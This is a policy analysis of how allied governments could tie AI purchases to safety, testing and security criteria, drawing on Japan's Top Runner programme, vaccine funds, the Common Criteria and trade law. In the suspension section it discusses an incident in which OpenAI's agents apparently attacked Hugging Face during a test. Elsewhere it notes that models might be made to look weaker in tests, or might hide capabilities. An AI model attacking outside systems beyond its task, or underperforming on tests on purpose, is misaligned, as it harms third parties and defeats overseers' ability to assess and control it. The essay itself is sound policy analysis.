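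Under Japan's Top Runner programme, officials start from the most efficient product on the market, allow for expected technical progress, and set a standard for a target year three to ten years away, according to a presentation for the Asia-Pacific forum APEC. By then, the weighted average efficiency of all the products a company sells in that category has to meet the standard. The International Energy Agency's summary, *Top Runner Programme*, notes that the rule also covers importers and that a company can still sell some less efficient models. *Japan's Top Runner Programme* describes the penalty for missing the target as "name and shame".

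The Energy Conservation Center, Japan, compared the early results with what officials had forecast. The table uses figures from ECCJ (2006).

| Product | Period | Forecast improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television sets | 1997–2003 | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| Video recorders | 1997–2003 | 58.7% | 73.6% |
| Air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
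| Freezers | 1998–2004 | 22.9% | 29.6% |

Petrol cars had improved by 22 per cent by 2004, close to the 23 per cent officials had expected by 2010. Across 13 product groups, the average improvement was 48 per cent, against a forecast of 35 per cent, according to bigEE, an online guide to energy efficiency.

Officials then raised the standards again, setting a new 2010 target for air conditioners and changing the measurement method to reflect real use more closely. Refrigerators improved by another 43 per cent between 2005 and 2010, according to ECCJ's *Briefing sheet*.

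This is a good record, but companies may have beaten nearly every forecast because the forecasts were easy to beat. Japan also introduced energy labels and a law on green public purchasing, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the standards. bigEE credits the standards and labels together with a 9.5 per cent rise in appliance makers' research spending. Some improvements may also not have been worth their cost. Kainou (2006), in *Quantitative Policy Evaluation of the Top Runner Method Household Appliance Efficiency Standards*, recommends a careful cost-benefit analysis before the government chooses which appliances to regulate, and finds that the results depend heavily on future electricity prices.

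The coalition could copy Japan's practice of announcing a standard in advance and basing it on something a company has already achieved, although Japan's notice period of three to ten years would be far too long. But the coalition has less room to tighten its standard, because an AI developer can turn down the contract, while an appliance maker could escape Japan's standard only by giving up the Japanese market. The coalition would also have to require every model to meet the standard instead of averaging across a developer's models, because a thief can steal the one left unprotected.

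### Ways to revise the criteria

With a fixed calendar, the coalition might publish new criteria every January and apply them from the following January. Developers would always have a year's notice, which makes the promise fairly credible. But if someone discovered a new danger in February 2027, the coalition would not publish a criterion for it until January 2028 or apply it until January 2029, almost two years after the discovery.

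With versioned criteria, the coalition could publish a new version whenever it needed one. The new version would apply to new suppliers immediately, while existing suppliers could sell under the old one for a grace period. That period should be long enough for a developer to recover what it spent to meet the old criteria, so its length in years should be roughly the up-front cost divided by the yearly profit. A developer that spent 60 and earns 30 a year would need two years. If it had spent only 5, it would need two months. The drawback is that agencies would keep buying under criteria the coalition already considers inadequate, and new suppliers would have to meet stricter terms than their established rivals.

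The coalition could avoid many revisions by tying the criteria to what a model can do. For example, it might require security level 3 for every frontier model, and level 4 for any model that can carry out a serious cyber attack without expert help. A developer planning a stronger model would know what protection the model needed, and the coalition would not have to change its terms when the model arrived. This is the most credible option and works quickly for dangers the coalition has foreseen. It does not address unforeseen ones, and it gives developers a reason to make their models look weaker in tests than they are.

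The coalition could also sign short contracts under a long commitment. It might promise to spend $2 billion a year for ten years but sign two-year contracts under the criteria in force at the time. Frontier does something similar with its carbon removal budget, although its individual contracts are longer. The coalition could then tighten its criteria every two years without breaking a contract. The developer in the example could count on only 60 of income, which just covers its costs. That may be enough for testing and disclosure, but few companies would build a secure data centre on a two-year contract.

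Under any of these arrangements, an independent panel could decide on revisions. This would probably slow them down, but it would keep the buyers from tightening the criteria just to get a better price. The vaccine fund's committee had nine to eleven members and needed a two-thirds majority of those present. The five organisations that chose the members included an association of large drug companies and another of manufacturers in developing countries, so neither part of the industry could easily pick a friendly committee. A panel on frontier AI would be harder to fill, because few people both understand the models well and have no ties to a developer.

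Governments could also set the result they want and let private regulators work out how to check it. The methods could then change without changing the promise. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market of this kind, in which AI companies behave more safely when they see that a regulator has invested in good detection. If the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe companies, a regulator that deters unsafe behaviour earns nothing and has little reason to keep investing. The paper recommends paying regulators unless they miss something they should have caught. The coalition could sensibly pay its assessors this way, provided someone else could discover what they had missed. However, the model is theoretical and assumes that governments can force every company to use a regulator, which a buyer cannot do.

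The best combination is probably capability-based criteria for foreseeable dangers and versioned criteria with a grace period for everything else, with a panel approving the changes. When a change can't wait, the coalition should pay existing suppliers' compliance costs, so that they lose nothing by having invested early. The panel would have to see the developer's accounts, as the vaccine committee did when a firm asked for a higher price because of new regulation. The fourth premise is therefore reasonably safe for gradual or foreseeable changes, but for sudden ones it holds only if the coalition has money in reserve.

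### Anthropic's rewritten policy

A developer can also change its own rules while the coalition's criteria stay the same. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more capable. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

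Anthropic would still have met a criterion that only required a published safety policy, since it had one before and after the change. The new version also provides for regular risk reports, so a coalition that scored developers on transparency might have given the company a higher mark just after it dropped its most demanding promise. A rule copied from Top Runner could also have failed, because if Anthropic's pledge had been the strictest in the industry, the "best on the market" would have become weaker as soon as the company dropped it. The coalition should therefore never lower a criterion just because the leading developer has weakened its commitments.

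It would be better to write the necessary safeguards into the purchase criteria than to require suppliers to keep every promise in the policy they submit with their bid. The criteria apply to every supplier, and a company cannot remove them by editing its own document. If the buyer held suppliers to their own policies, a developer that promised little would be less likely to break a promise than one that promised a lot, and policies would soon become vague.

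A pause is too expensive to handle this way, since on the earlier figures a month's delay costs a developer $500 million, half of what it would earn from the whole coalition in a year. Anthropic would probably have given up the contract rather than accept an open-ended duty to pause alone. Its fear that less careful rivals would overtake it is reasonable, and it did later delay training a model over security concerns, when the old pledge no longer applied. The coalition can more realistically require a developer to have matching safeguards in place before it supplies a model above a certain capability.

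### Suspending a supplier after an incident

The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case because the three criteria drafted earlier don't require a developer to contain its own agents during a test. They cover only dangerous requests, theft of model weights and disclosure, so OpenAI could have remained a qualifying supplier as long as it reported the incident on time. The attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. A 72-hour deadline that starts when the developer discovers the incident would have expired on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

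The coalition would presumably want a new criterion on containment, but under the January calendar it would not apply until 2028. Suspension is the only tool that works within days, and it needs its own legal basis because the supplier may not have broken any criterion.

The vaccine contracts allowed GAVI and the World Bank, acting together, to suspend payments for a vaccine if it lost its licence or its WHO approval, if the manufacturer seriously breached its obligations, or if an official body was conducting a material investigation. They then had up to 60 working days to look for a remedy, and could cancel the arrangement if they found none. They could also suspend payments if they decided that the fund's objectives had suffered an "irremediable dilution". A phrase that vague would worry an AI developer, because a buyer could use it to win a concession on something else.

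OpenAI should have been suspended briefly under a similar clause with narrower grounds. The assessor would propose the suspension after a serious incident, and the independent panel would confirm or lift it within, say, ten days. A member government in a dispute with the supplier would take no part. On the vaccine fund's timetable, a suspension that began on 23 July could have lasted until mid-October at most. OpenAI and outside investigators had published their reports by the end of August, so the panel would have had a good deal of evidence well before mid-October.

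Agencies should not have had to switch off their models at once. A ministry's drafting assistant was no more dangerous on 21 July than it had been a month earlier, because OpenAI's failure was in how it ran its own tests. During a suspension, the coalition should stop new orders and top-ups and let agencies keep using the models for approved purposes. But an agency that lets the same models act on its systems without close supervision should restrict that use until investigators know the cause.

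If the panel then disqualified the supplier, agencies would need several months to move to another. Making the supplier pay for the move would give it a reason to fix the problem quickly.

A freeze on new orders is a fairly mild penalty. Twelve weeks without any sales to the coalition would cost the developer in the earlier example about $230 million in profit, and losing only new orders would cost much less. But officials might actually impose a freeze. If the rules required agencies to stop using a leading model overnight, ministers would almost certainly find a reason not to apply them.

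### Lobbying and political redefinition

Each revision gives companies another chance to lobby for criteria that suit them. An AI developer benefits most from a criterion that it already meets but that a competitor would have to spend, for example, $400 million to meet. The developer pays nothing and may gain the competitor's share of the contract.

It can be hard to tell lobbying from good advice, as with the security criterion. Some developers, such as the French company Mistral, publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. A rule that suppliers must protect their weights against theft would exclude those models. There is a serious argument for excluding them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. But developers that keep their weights secret would make the same argument out of self-interest, and the French government might reasonably suspect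 that those developers had written the rule.

For every proposed change, the coalition could publish which developers already comply and what compliance would cost the others. A criterion that all the leading companies already meet can still be useful, because it stops them from becoming less careful. It is suspect if it costs them nothing, keeps newcomers out and has little connection to a particular harm. Kremer and colleagues suggest having several groups compete to design a commitment, and the panel could choose among competing drafts of a new criterion in the same way.

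Governments have their own reasons to change what the criteria mean. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma that models should not favour. Under the previous administration, federal guidance on biased AI had mainly concerned unfair treatment based on characteristics such as race or sex. A developer that had worked to meet one government's idea of an unbiased model could see the next government treat some of that work as bias.

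The order shows that a purchase condition can change direction after an election without new legislation. It also includes a useful contract term that makes the supplier pay to take its model out of service if an agency ends the contract because the supplier broke the order's rules and didn't fix the violation within a reasonable time. The coalition could use the same term when it disqualifies a developer for poor security. But no agreed test can measure whether a supplier meets the order's standard, so suppliers have to guess how officials will apply it.

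To limit this risk, the coalition should restrict the shared criteria to testing, security and transparency about severe harms, and should name the test and the pass mark for each criterion before accepting it. "No successful theft in eight weeks" would meet that requirement, but "neutral" would not yet. Requiring a two-thirds vote to redefine a criterion would also help, because in a coalition of five governments, four would have to agree. But a government that lost the vote could still apply its own definition to its own purchases, and in the earlier example the United States alone accounts for most of the coalition's spending.

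## How allied governments could bind themselves to a joint commitment

The other members could respond to such a government only in ways that depend on what it has signed. EU countries have jointly bought vaccines, gas and ammunition, but they did so to obtain products they wanted, whereas members of this coalition would have to promise to go without a useful product when its developer fails to qualify.

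### Three degrees of commitment

In the loosest joint commitment, governments would adopt the same purchase criteria and accept each other's assessments, but each would still decide what to buy. They could go further and sign a legally binding pledge to buy only from qualifying suppliers. Or they could pay into a common fund that tops up purchases from those suppliers.

| | Shared criteria, separate purchases | Binding pledge | Common fund |
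|---|---|---|---|
| What a government gives up | Some control over its own tests | The freedom to buy the best model if its developer does not qualify | Money, before it knows who will qualify |
| What enforces it | Reputation, and the other members' right to stop accepting its certificates | National courts, if members write the pledge into procurement law | A trustee that holds the money |
| How a member leaves | It goes back to its own criteria | It gives notice, say two years ahead | It stops paying in, but gets nothing back |

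A treaty alone would probably not enforce the pledge, because governments rarely take an ally to court over what its agencies buy. But if each member put the pledge into its own procurement law, a qualifying supplier that lost a contract to a non-qualifying one could sue, and it would have the money and a strong motive to do so.

The fund is easier to enforce than the pledge because governments have already paid into it. The vaccine donors partly achieved this by letting the World Bank put their pledges on its balance sheet. But the fund doesn't replace the pledge, because a government that has paid into it can still buy from any supplier.

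### Why a member would break its promise

Suppose two governments want a developer to improve its security. Whenever one refuses to buy the developer's new model, the extra pressure on the developer is worth 4 to each government. The government that refuses also loses 6, because its agencies go without the model.

| | B refuses | B buys |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 2, B gains 4 |
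| A buys | A gains 4, B loses 2 | Neither gains |

A and B both do better if both refuse than if both buy. But each is better off by 2 if it buys, whatever the other does, so both will buy unless they have some way to hold each other to the promise.

The problem changes if neither government is large enough to influence the developer alone. Suppose the developer improves its security only if both refuse to buy, and that this improvement is worth 8 to each government. Each government loses 6 by refusing, so it gains 2 overall if both refuse, loses 6 if it refuses alone, and gains nothing if it buys. It should therefore refuse if it is more than 75 per cent sure that the other will. This may be closer to the real case, since a developer complies only when the profit it would lose exceeds the cost of complying. When a coalition needs every member, the main difficulty is trust. If it has members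 to spare, each is again tempted to keep buying and let the others refuse.

A developer can add to the temptation to break a joint commitment by offering one member early access to a new model. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) describes how Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. A developer that wanted to break up a coalition could choose countries in the same way, though Anthropic was not trying to do so. A cyber defence agency would find it very hard to turn down a model that a neighbouring country already had.

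### Deposits, publication and minimum membership

Each member could deposit money and forfeit it if it bought from a non-qualifying supplier. In the first example, any deposit above 2 makes refusing to buy from such a supplier the better choice, whatever the other government does. If the members detect only half of the forbidden purchases, the deposit must exceed 4.

Deposits would deter members from breaking the commitment only when they had little to gain by it. In the earlier example of two competing models, refusing the better one cost governments $200 million a year when the gap was narrow and $2 billion when it was wide. A parliament might agree to deposit about $200 million, but is unlikely to deposit $2 billion. A more realistic rule would let a member buy a non-qualifying model in an emergency if it published its reasons and paid a fee into the common fund. The fee would make exceptions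 costly without forcing a government with an urgent need to leave the commitment.

Cheating would be easier to spot if the members published their purchases, provided they included what they bought through cloud companies, which bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. Intelligence agencies would refuse to publish theirs, but auditors with security clearance could check those purchases and report only whether the agency had kept to the pledge. If the members exempted classified work entirely, a developer that ignored the criteria could keep some of its most valuable government customers.

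The pledge could also take effect only when enough governments had joined. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed 11 ratifications from countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption. For this pledge, a threshold based on purchases makes more sense than one based on the number of countries. A developer with compliance costs of $400 million a year and a profit margin of 50 per cent would need at least $800 million a year in coalition sales to make complying worthwhile. Members would not have to refuse any purchases until their combined spending reached that level.

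This rule protects a government from being the only one to refuse, so it deals well with the problem of trust, but it does nothing to stop a member from cheating later. It also gives a large country a veto. In the earlier example, the other governments buy only $600 million, so they could not reach the minimum without the United States.

### Common Criteria: shared tests, separate purchases

Governments have run a version of the loosest arrangement since 1998, when Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States agreed to accept each other's security evaluations of IT products such as firewalls and operating systems. About 30 countries now belong to this agreement, called the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. A vendor pays a licensed laboratory to evaluate its product, and a national body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Other members accept the certificate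 without repeating the evaluation, including members that don't issue certificates themselves.

The arrangement is not legally binding, yet it has lasted for almost three decades. Vendors like it because one evaluation lets them sell in many markets. Governments can also attach their own purchase rules to the shared certificates. In 2002, for example, the United States began requiring evaluated products for national security systems. Before a country can issue certificates, the other members observe its work on real products, and they check it again periodically. A coalition buying AI could copy this process almost unchanged.

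Critics complain that the process is slow and expensive, and that evaluators examine documents more closely than they attack products. Microsoft began selling Windows 2000 in February 2000 but received its certificate in October 2002, a year after releasing the next version, Windows XP. With a similar delay, a frontier model would be obsolete long before it was certified. A certificate also covers only a specific version and configuration, so a customer that installs a security update may no longer be running the certified product.

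The members have also become more cautious. They used to recognise evaluations up to the fourth of seven levels, but under a 2014 revision they generally stop at the second unless they have jointly written a profile for that type of product. Governments apparently trusted each other's basic checks more than their demanding ones. The security criterion for AI depends on a demanding staged break-in, so the coalition would probably have to send a joint team instead of asking Germany to accept a Japanese team's findings, or Japan to accept a German team's.

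### The institutes as a technical base

Several governments already have staff who could form such teams. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists the members of the international network of AI safety institutes as Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office. In the network's first joint exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. The institutes would therefore have to agree on test details, such as how many attempts the tester makes, before they could accept each other's scores.

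*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would give the network far more power. The network would oversee audits of models, information security and company governance, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. But the paper also quotes the British institute's view that evaluations cannot yet act as a "certification" that a system is safe.

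A buying coalition needs an institute only to confirm specific test results, such as that a model gave no serious help in 3,000 attempts, not to certify that the model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues report Righetti's argument that a model which can't do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, while one that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help anyone build a weapon. Members could therefore fairly readily accept a finding that a model lacks a capability, as long as they had checked that the model wasn't hiding it. They would argue more over what it means when a test finds that a model has the capability.

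Cooperation between the institutes is still mostly an exchange of advice. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers from Britain and Norway agreed in November 2026 to explore sharing good practice on testing and security. It does not commit either country to accept the other's test results, let alone base purchases on them.

### The pledge on steel and cement

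The Industrial Deep Decarbonisation Initiative has taken the next step by trying a shared promise about purchases. Britain and India lead this group of governments, and the UN's industrial development agency coordinates it. Governments that sign its green public procurement pledge choose among four levels. The easiest required them to start asking, by 2025, for data on the emissions of steel, cement and concrete used in public construction. At a higher level, they promise to require low-emission materials from 2030, and at the top level, to use some material made with almost no emissions in selected projects.

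Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States had signed up by the end of 2023. The choice of levels made joining easier, but it also means a steelmaker can't treat the signatories' combined budgets as demand for one product. Signatories at the same level may also define "low-emission" differently.

It is too early to judge the purchases, since the main deadlines fall in 2030, but the pledge did not stop President Trump from revoking the executive order behind Buy Clean, the federal programme for purchasing low-emission materials, in January 2025. The other signatories had no deposit to keep and no court in which to enforce the pledge. A steelmaker that had invested because of the pledge would have lost what was probably its largest promised customer.

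A pledge on AI could easily lose its largest buyer if it rested on executive orders. Legislation would be harder to reverse, but also harder to pass.

### When trade law allows the criteria

Members of the World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement open their larger public contracts to each other's companies. The United States, the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia belong to it, but China and India do not. A coalition of members would have to show that its criteria were not a disguised way of keeping out foreign suppliers.

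Under the agreement, governments can set technical specifications that do not create "unnecessary obstacles to international trade". Specifications can cover a product's performance, safety and production methods. Where appropriate, governments should describe performance instead of design and use international standards if any exist. They may not take advice on a specification from an interested company in a way that would prevent fair competition. This rule would apply when the leading developers offered to help write the coalition's criteria.

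A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons fits these rules well, because it concerns how the product performs. A requirement to protect that model's weights probably fits too. Criteria that cover the whole company are harder to fit, because how a developer guards one model has little to do with the quality of another. The coalition could make company-wide security a condition for bidding, but the agreement limits such conditions to what is essential to show that a supplier can do the job, and a developer with weak security elsewhere may still be able to run a chatbot for a tax office.

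The best legal basis for the company-wide criteria is probably the agreement's exception for measures necessary to protect public safety or human life. Governments cannot use this exception to discriminate arbitrarily, so it suits an offer open to every developer on the same terms.

The security exception covers only weapons and purchases "indispensable for national security or for national defence purposes". A model for intelligence analysis would qualify, but a drafting assistant for an agriculture ministry probably would not. Governments have wide discretion over what they consider necessary, but in a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia over a similar clause in the rules on trade in goods, a WTO panel held that this discretion has limits.

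A developer that has just lost a contract is more likely to bring a case than another government is, because the agreement requires members to let suppliers challenge a purchase before a domestic court or review body. The coalition should therefore explain in advance which harm each criterion prevents and why a milder rule would not be enough.

### The American position since the summer

The US government currently prefers voluntary measures. A draft of the June 2026 executive order would have made 90 days of testing mandatory, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. In the version Trump signed, companies can volunteer their models for review 30 days before release.

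On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which develops the Grok models. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The one-page text has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

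The companies have since accepted some deadlines. After they met with officials on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire an external auditor by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

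The accord is becoming more concrete, but it lacks most of what a buyer would need. Each company can choose its own auditor, no model has to meet a minimum score, and a company that misses a deadline loses no federal business. The accord may matter more in court. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

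The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring thinks may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. Governments could reduce this risk by writing the standards themselves as purchase criteria, since the companies would then have less to agree on with each other.

Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation, and a federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in early February 2027. Either could change the American position. For now, the United States might join an arrangement like the Common Criteria, which would not restrict what it buys, but it is very unlikely to sign a pledge that lets foreign assessors decide which American models the Defense Department can buy.

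### Belfield's American-led partnership

Belfield proposes a much larger project in which the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies would train frontier models together. The allies would include Britain, EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. He compares it with the F-35 fighter programme, where countries that paid more got earlier access and more of the work. An AMC is a small part of the plan. The partners would use it to order the next generation of AI chips for a shared computing cluster, so it would secure hardware rather than reward safer suppliers.

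He considers decisions by consensus, by simple majority, and by votes weighted by funding, but thinks that under any of them the governments could deadlock or the United States could be outvoted. He therefore expects the US government to consult the allies but make the decisions itself. The allies would be protected by the right to complain and, in the end, to withdraw.

The same problem would arise in a buying coalition. If votes followed spending, the United States would have 70 per cent of them in the earlier example and could rewrite the criteria alone. Giving each country one vote would let the other members dictate terms to the government that supplied most of the money. The coalition could prevent both outcomes by requiring any change to have the support of two-thirds of the countries and of members that provide two-thirds of the spending, although this would give the United States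 a veto over every revision.

An ally's threat to withdraw is serious only if the ally has something the project needs. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, which makes machines essential for producing advanced chips. Belfield concludes that a rival project built by the allies without the United States would be a poor second best, partly because East Asian countries depend on American military protection.

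He ranks the partnership above private and purely national projects on safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. That ranking still seems right, and events in 2026 have made the partnership look less feasible. The June order against foreign access to Anthropic's top models came less than two weeks after the company announced the expansion to partner countries, although the US government later lifted it. Before paying for a shared cluster in the United States, an ally would have to consider whether it could lose access just as quickly.

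### Who might join

Three existing groups could provide most of the members.

| Group | Members | What it would bring | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica declaration of November 2026 | The US, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the UK | The largest buyer and several countries important to the supply chain | It deals with supply chains, and the US leads it |
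| Call for control of September 2026 | 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Norway and Singapore, and the European Commission | Agreement on mandatory testing and common standards | The US, the UK, France and Japan did not sign at the launch |
| Network of AI institutes | The members listed by Belfield | People who can test models | It has no role in purchasing |

UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration* describes the Pax Silica text as a plan to protect technology and infrastructure and reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers. The signatories will set up working groups on security and AI deployment, which could in principle discuss purchase criteria. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign soon afterwards.

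The other declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, comes closer to what a buying coalition would want. It calls for mandatory testing before deployment, enough access for evaluators, common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. It does not mention procurement. The procurement agreement covers 14 of the 20 countries, so those 14 would at least face the same trade rules.

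Britain did not sign the call, although it has one of the strongest institutes. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised British leadership on a global agreement and that Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. Canada's AI minister has called for coalitions of like-minded countries. A sensible first group would be Britain, Canada, Australia, Germany, Norway, Singapore and the European Commission. It would be small enough to agree on a test and would include several institutes able to run it.

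Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports that the US State Department has warned that Pax Silica partners cannot also support initiatives with "a competing vision for super intelligence". The warning was about China's new AI organisation, but it is vague enough that an ally might worry it could also cover setting safety terms for American companies without American consent.

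### Common criteria and national champions

Many of these governments would also like to support their own AI companies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes doing so through public purchasing. According to Huxiu's Chinese summary of the article, *拼不过中美，又不甘依附* (2026), EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Binding orders could help young AI companies raise money, as launch orders did for Airbus. The article also recommends writing security, control and reciprocal market access into the terms.

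Governments can adopt common criteria and still favour a national supplier, as long as that supplier has to meet them too. Companies from several countries have already accepted similar principles. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver, the UAE's G42 and China's Zhipu. They promised to assess severe risks, set limits and protect unreleased weights. The commitments are voluntary and each company wrote its own limits, so a common pass mark would be much more demanding.

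The conflict begins when a government reserves part of its budget for domestic firms. If the members, excluding the United States, reserved a third of their $600 million, foreign developers would compete for the remaining $400 million. A developer that won all of it would earn only $200 million in profit, half the cost of complying. The reserved contracts might also break the procurement agreement, and a minister whose preferred company failed the test would press for an easier one. Governments that want to build up a domestic company should pay for its research from a separate budget and not change the criteria.

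### A coalition without the United States

Such a coalition's purchases would not be enough to get American developers to make safer models. If four developers shared its $600 million of purchases equally, each would earn $75 million in profit, $325 million less than the cost of complying. To cover the shortfall, the top-up fund would have to pay out $1.3 billion a year, more than twice what the governments were spending on the models.

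Allied governments would have far more influence if they controlled access to their whole markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members admit only AI companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. If those markets brought in 10 per cent of Anthropic's $67 billion in revenue, losing access to them would cost the company more than $3 billion in yearly profit. The 10 per cent is only illustrative, but private sales are clearly worth much more than government contracts. However, this would be regulation rather than a purchase commitment, and businesses would lose access to the best models if a developer chose to leave. The US government might also retaliate.

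Winter-Levy advises middle powers to look for leverage at chokepoints in the AI supply chain. Withholding chip-making machines to improve a developer's security would be far out of proportion, but a country that could withhold them is less likely to be cut off for asking difficult questions.

The coalition could more usefully ask for things that cost developers little. The six companies that signed the White House accord already have to hire outside auditors. The coalition could buy only from developers that let its institutes read the full audit, question the auditor and test each model before release. Most of the extra cost would be staff time, so $75 million in profit might well be enough to persuade developers to agree. The US government could still object to foreign officials seeing security details, but the coalition could leave those to an American assessor that it had checked the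 way Common Criteria members check each other.

The fifth premise is therefore fairly strong for shared criteria, which governments have maintained for decades in a similar field, but weak for a binding pledge that includes the United States. A few willing governments could create a common fund, but they would get more from spending it on assurance tools, where the sellers are small and $100 million a year is a lot of money.
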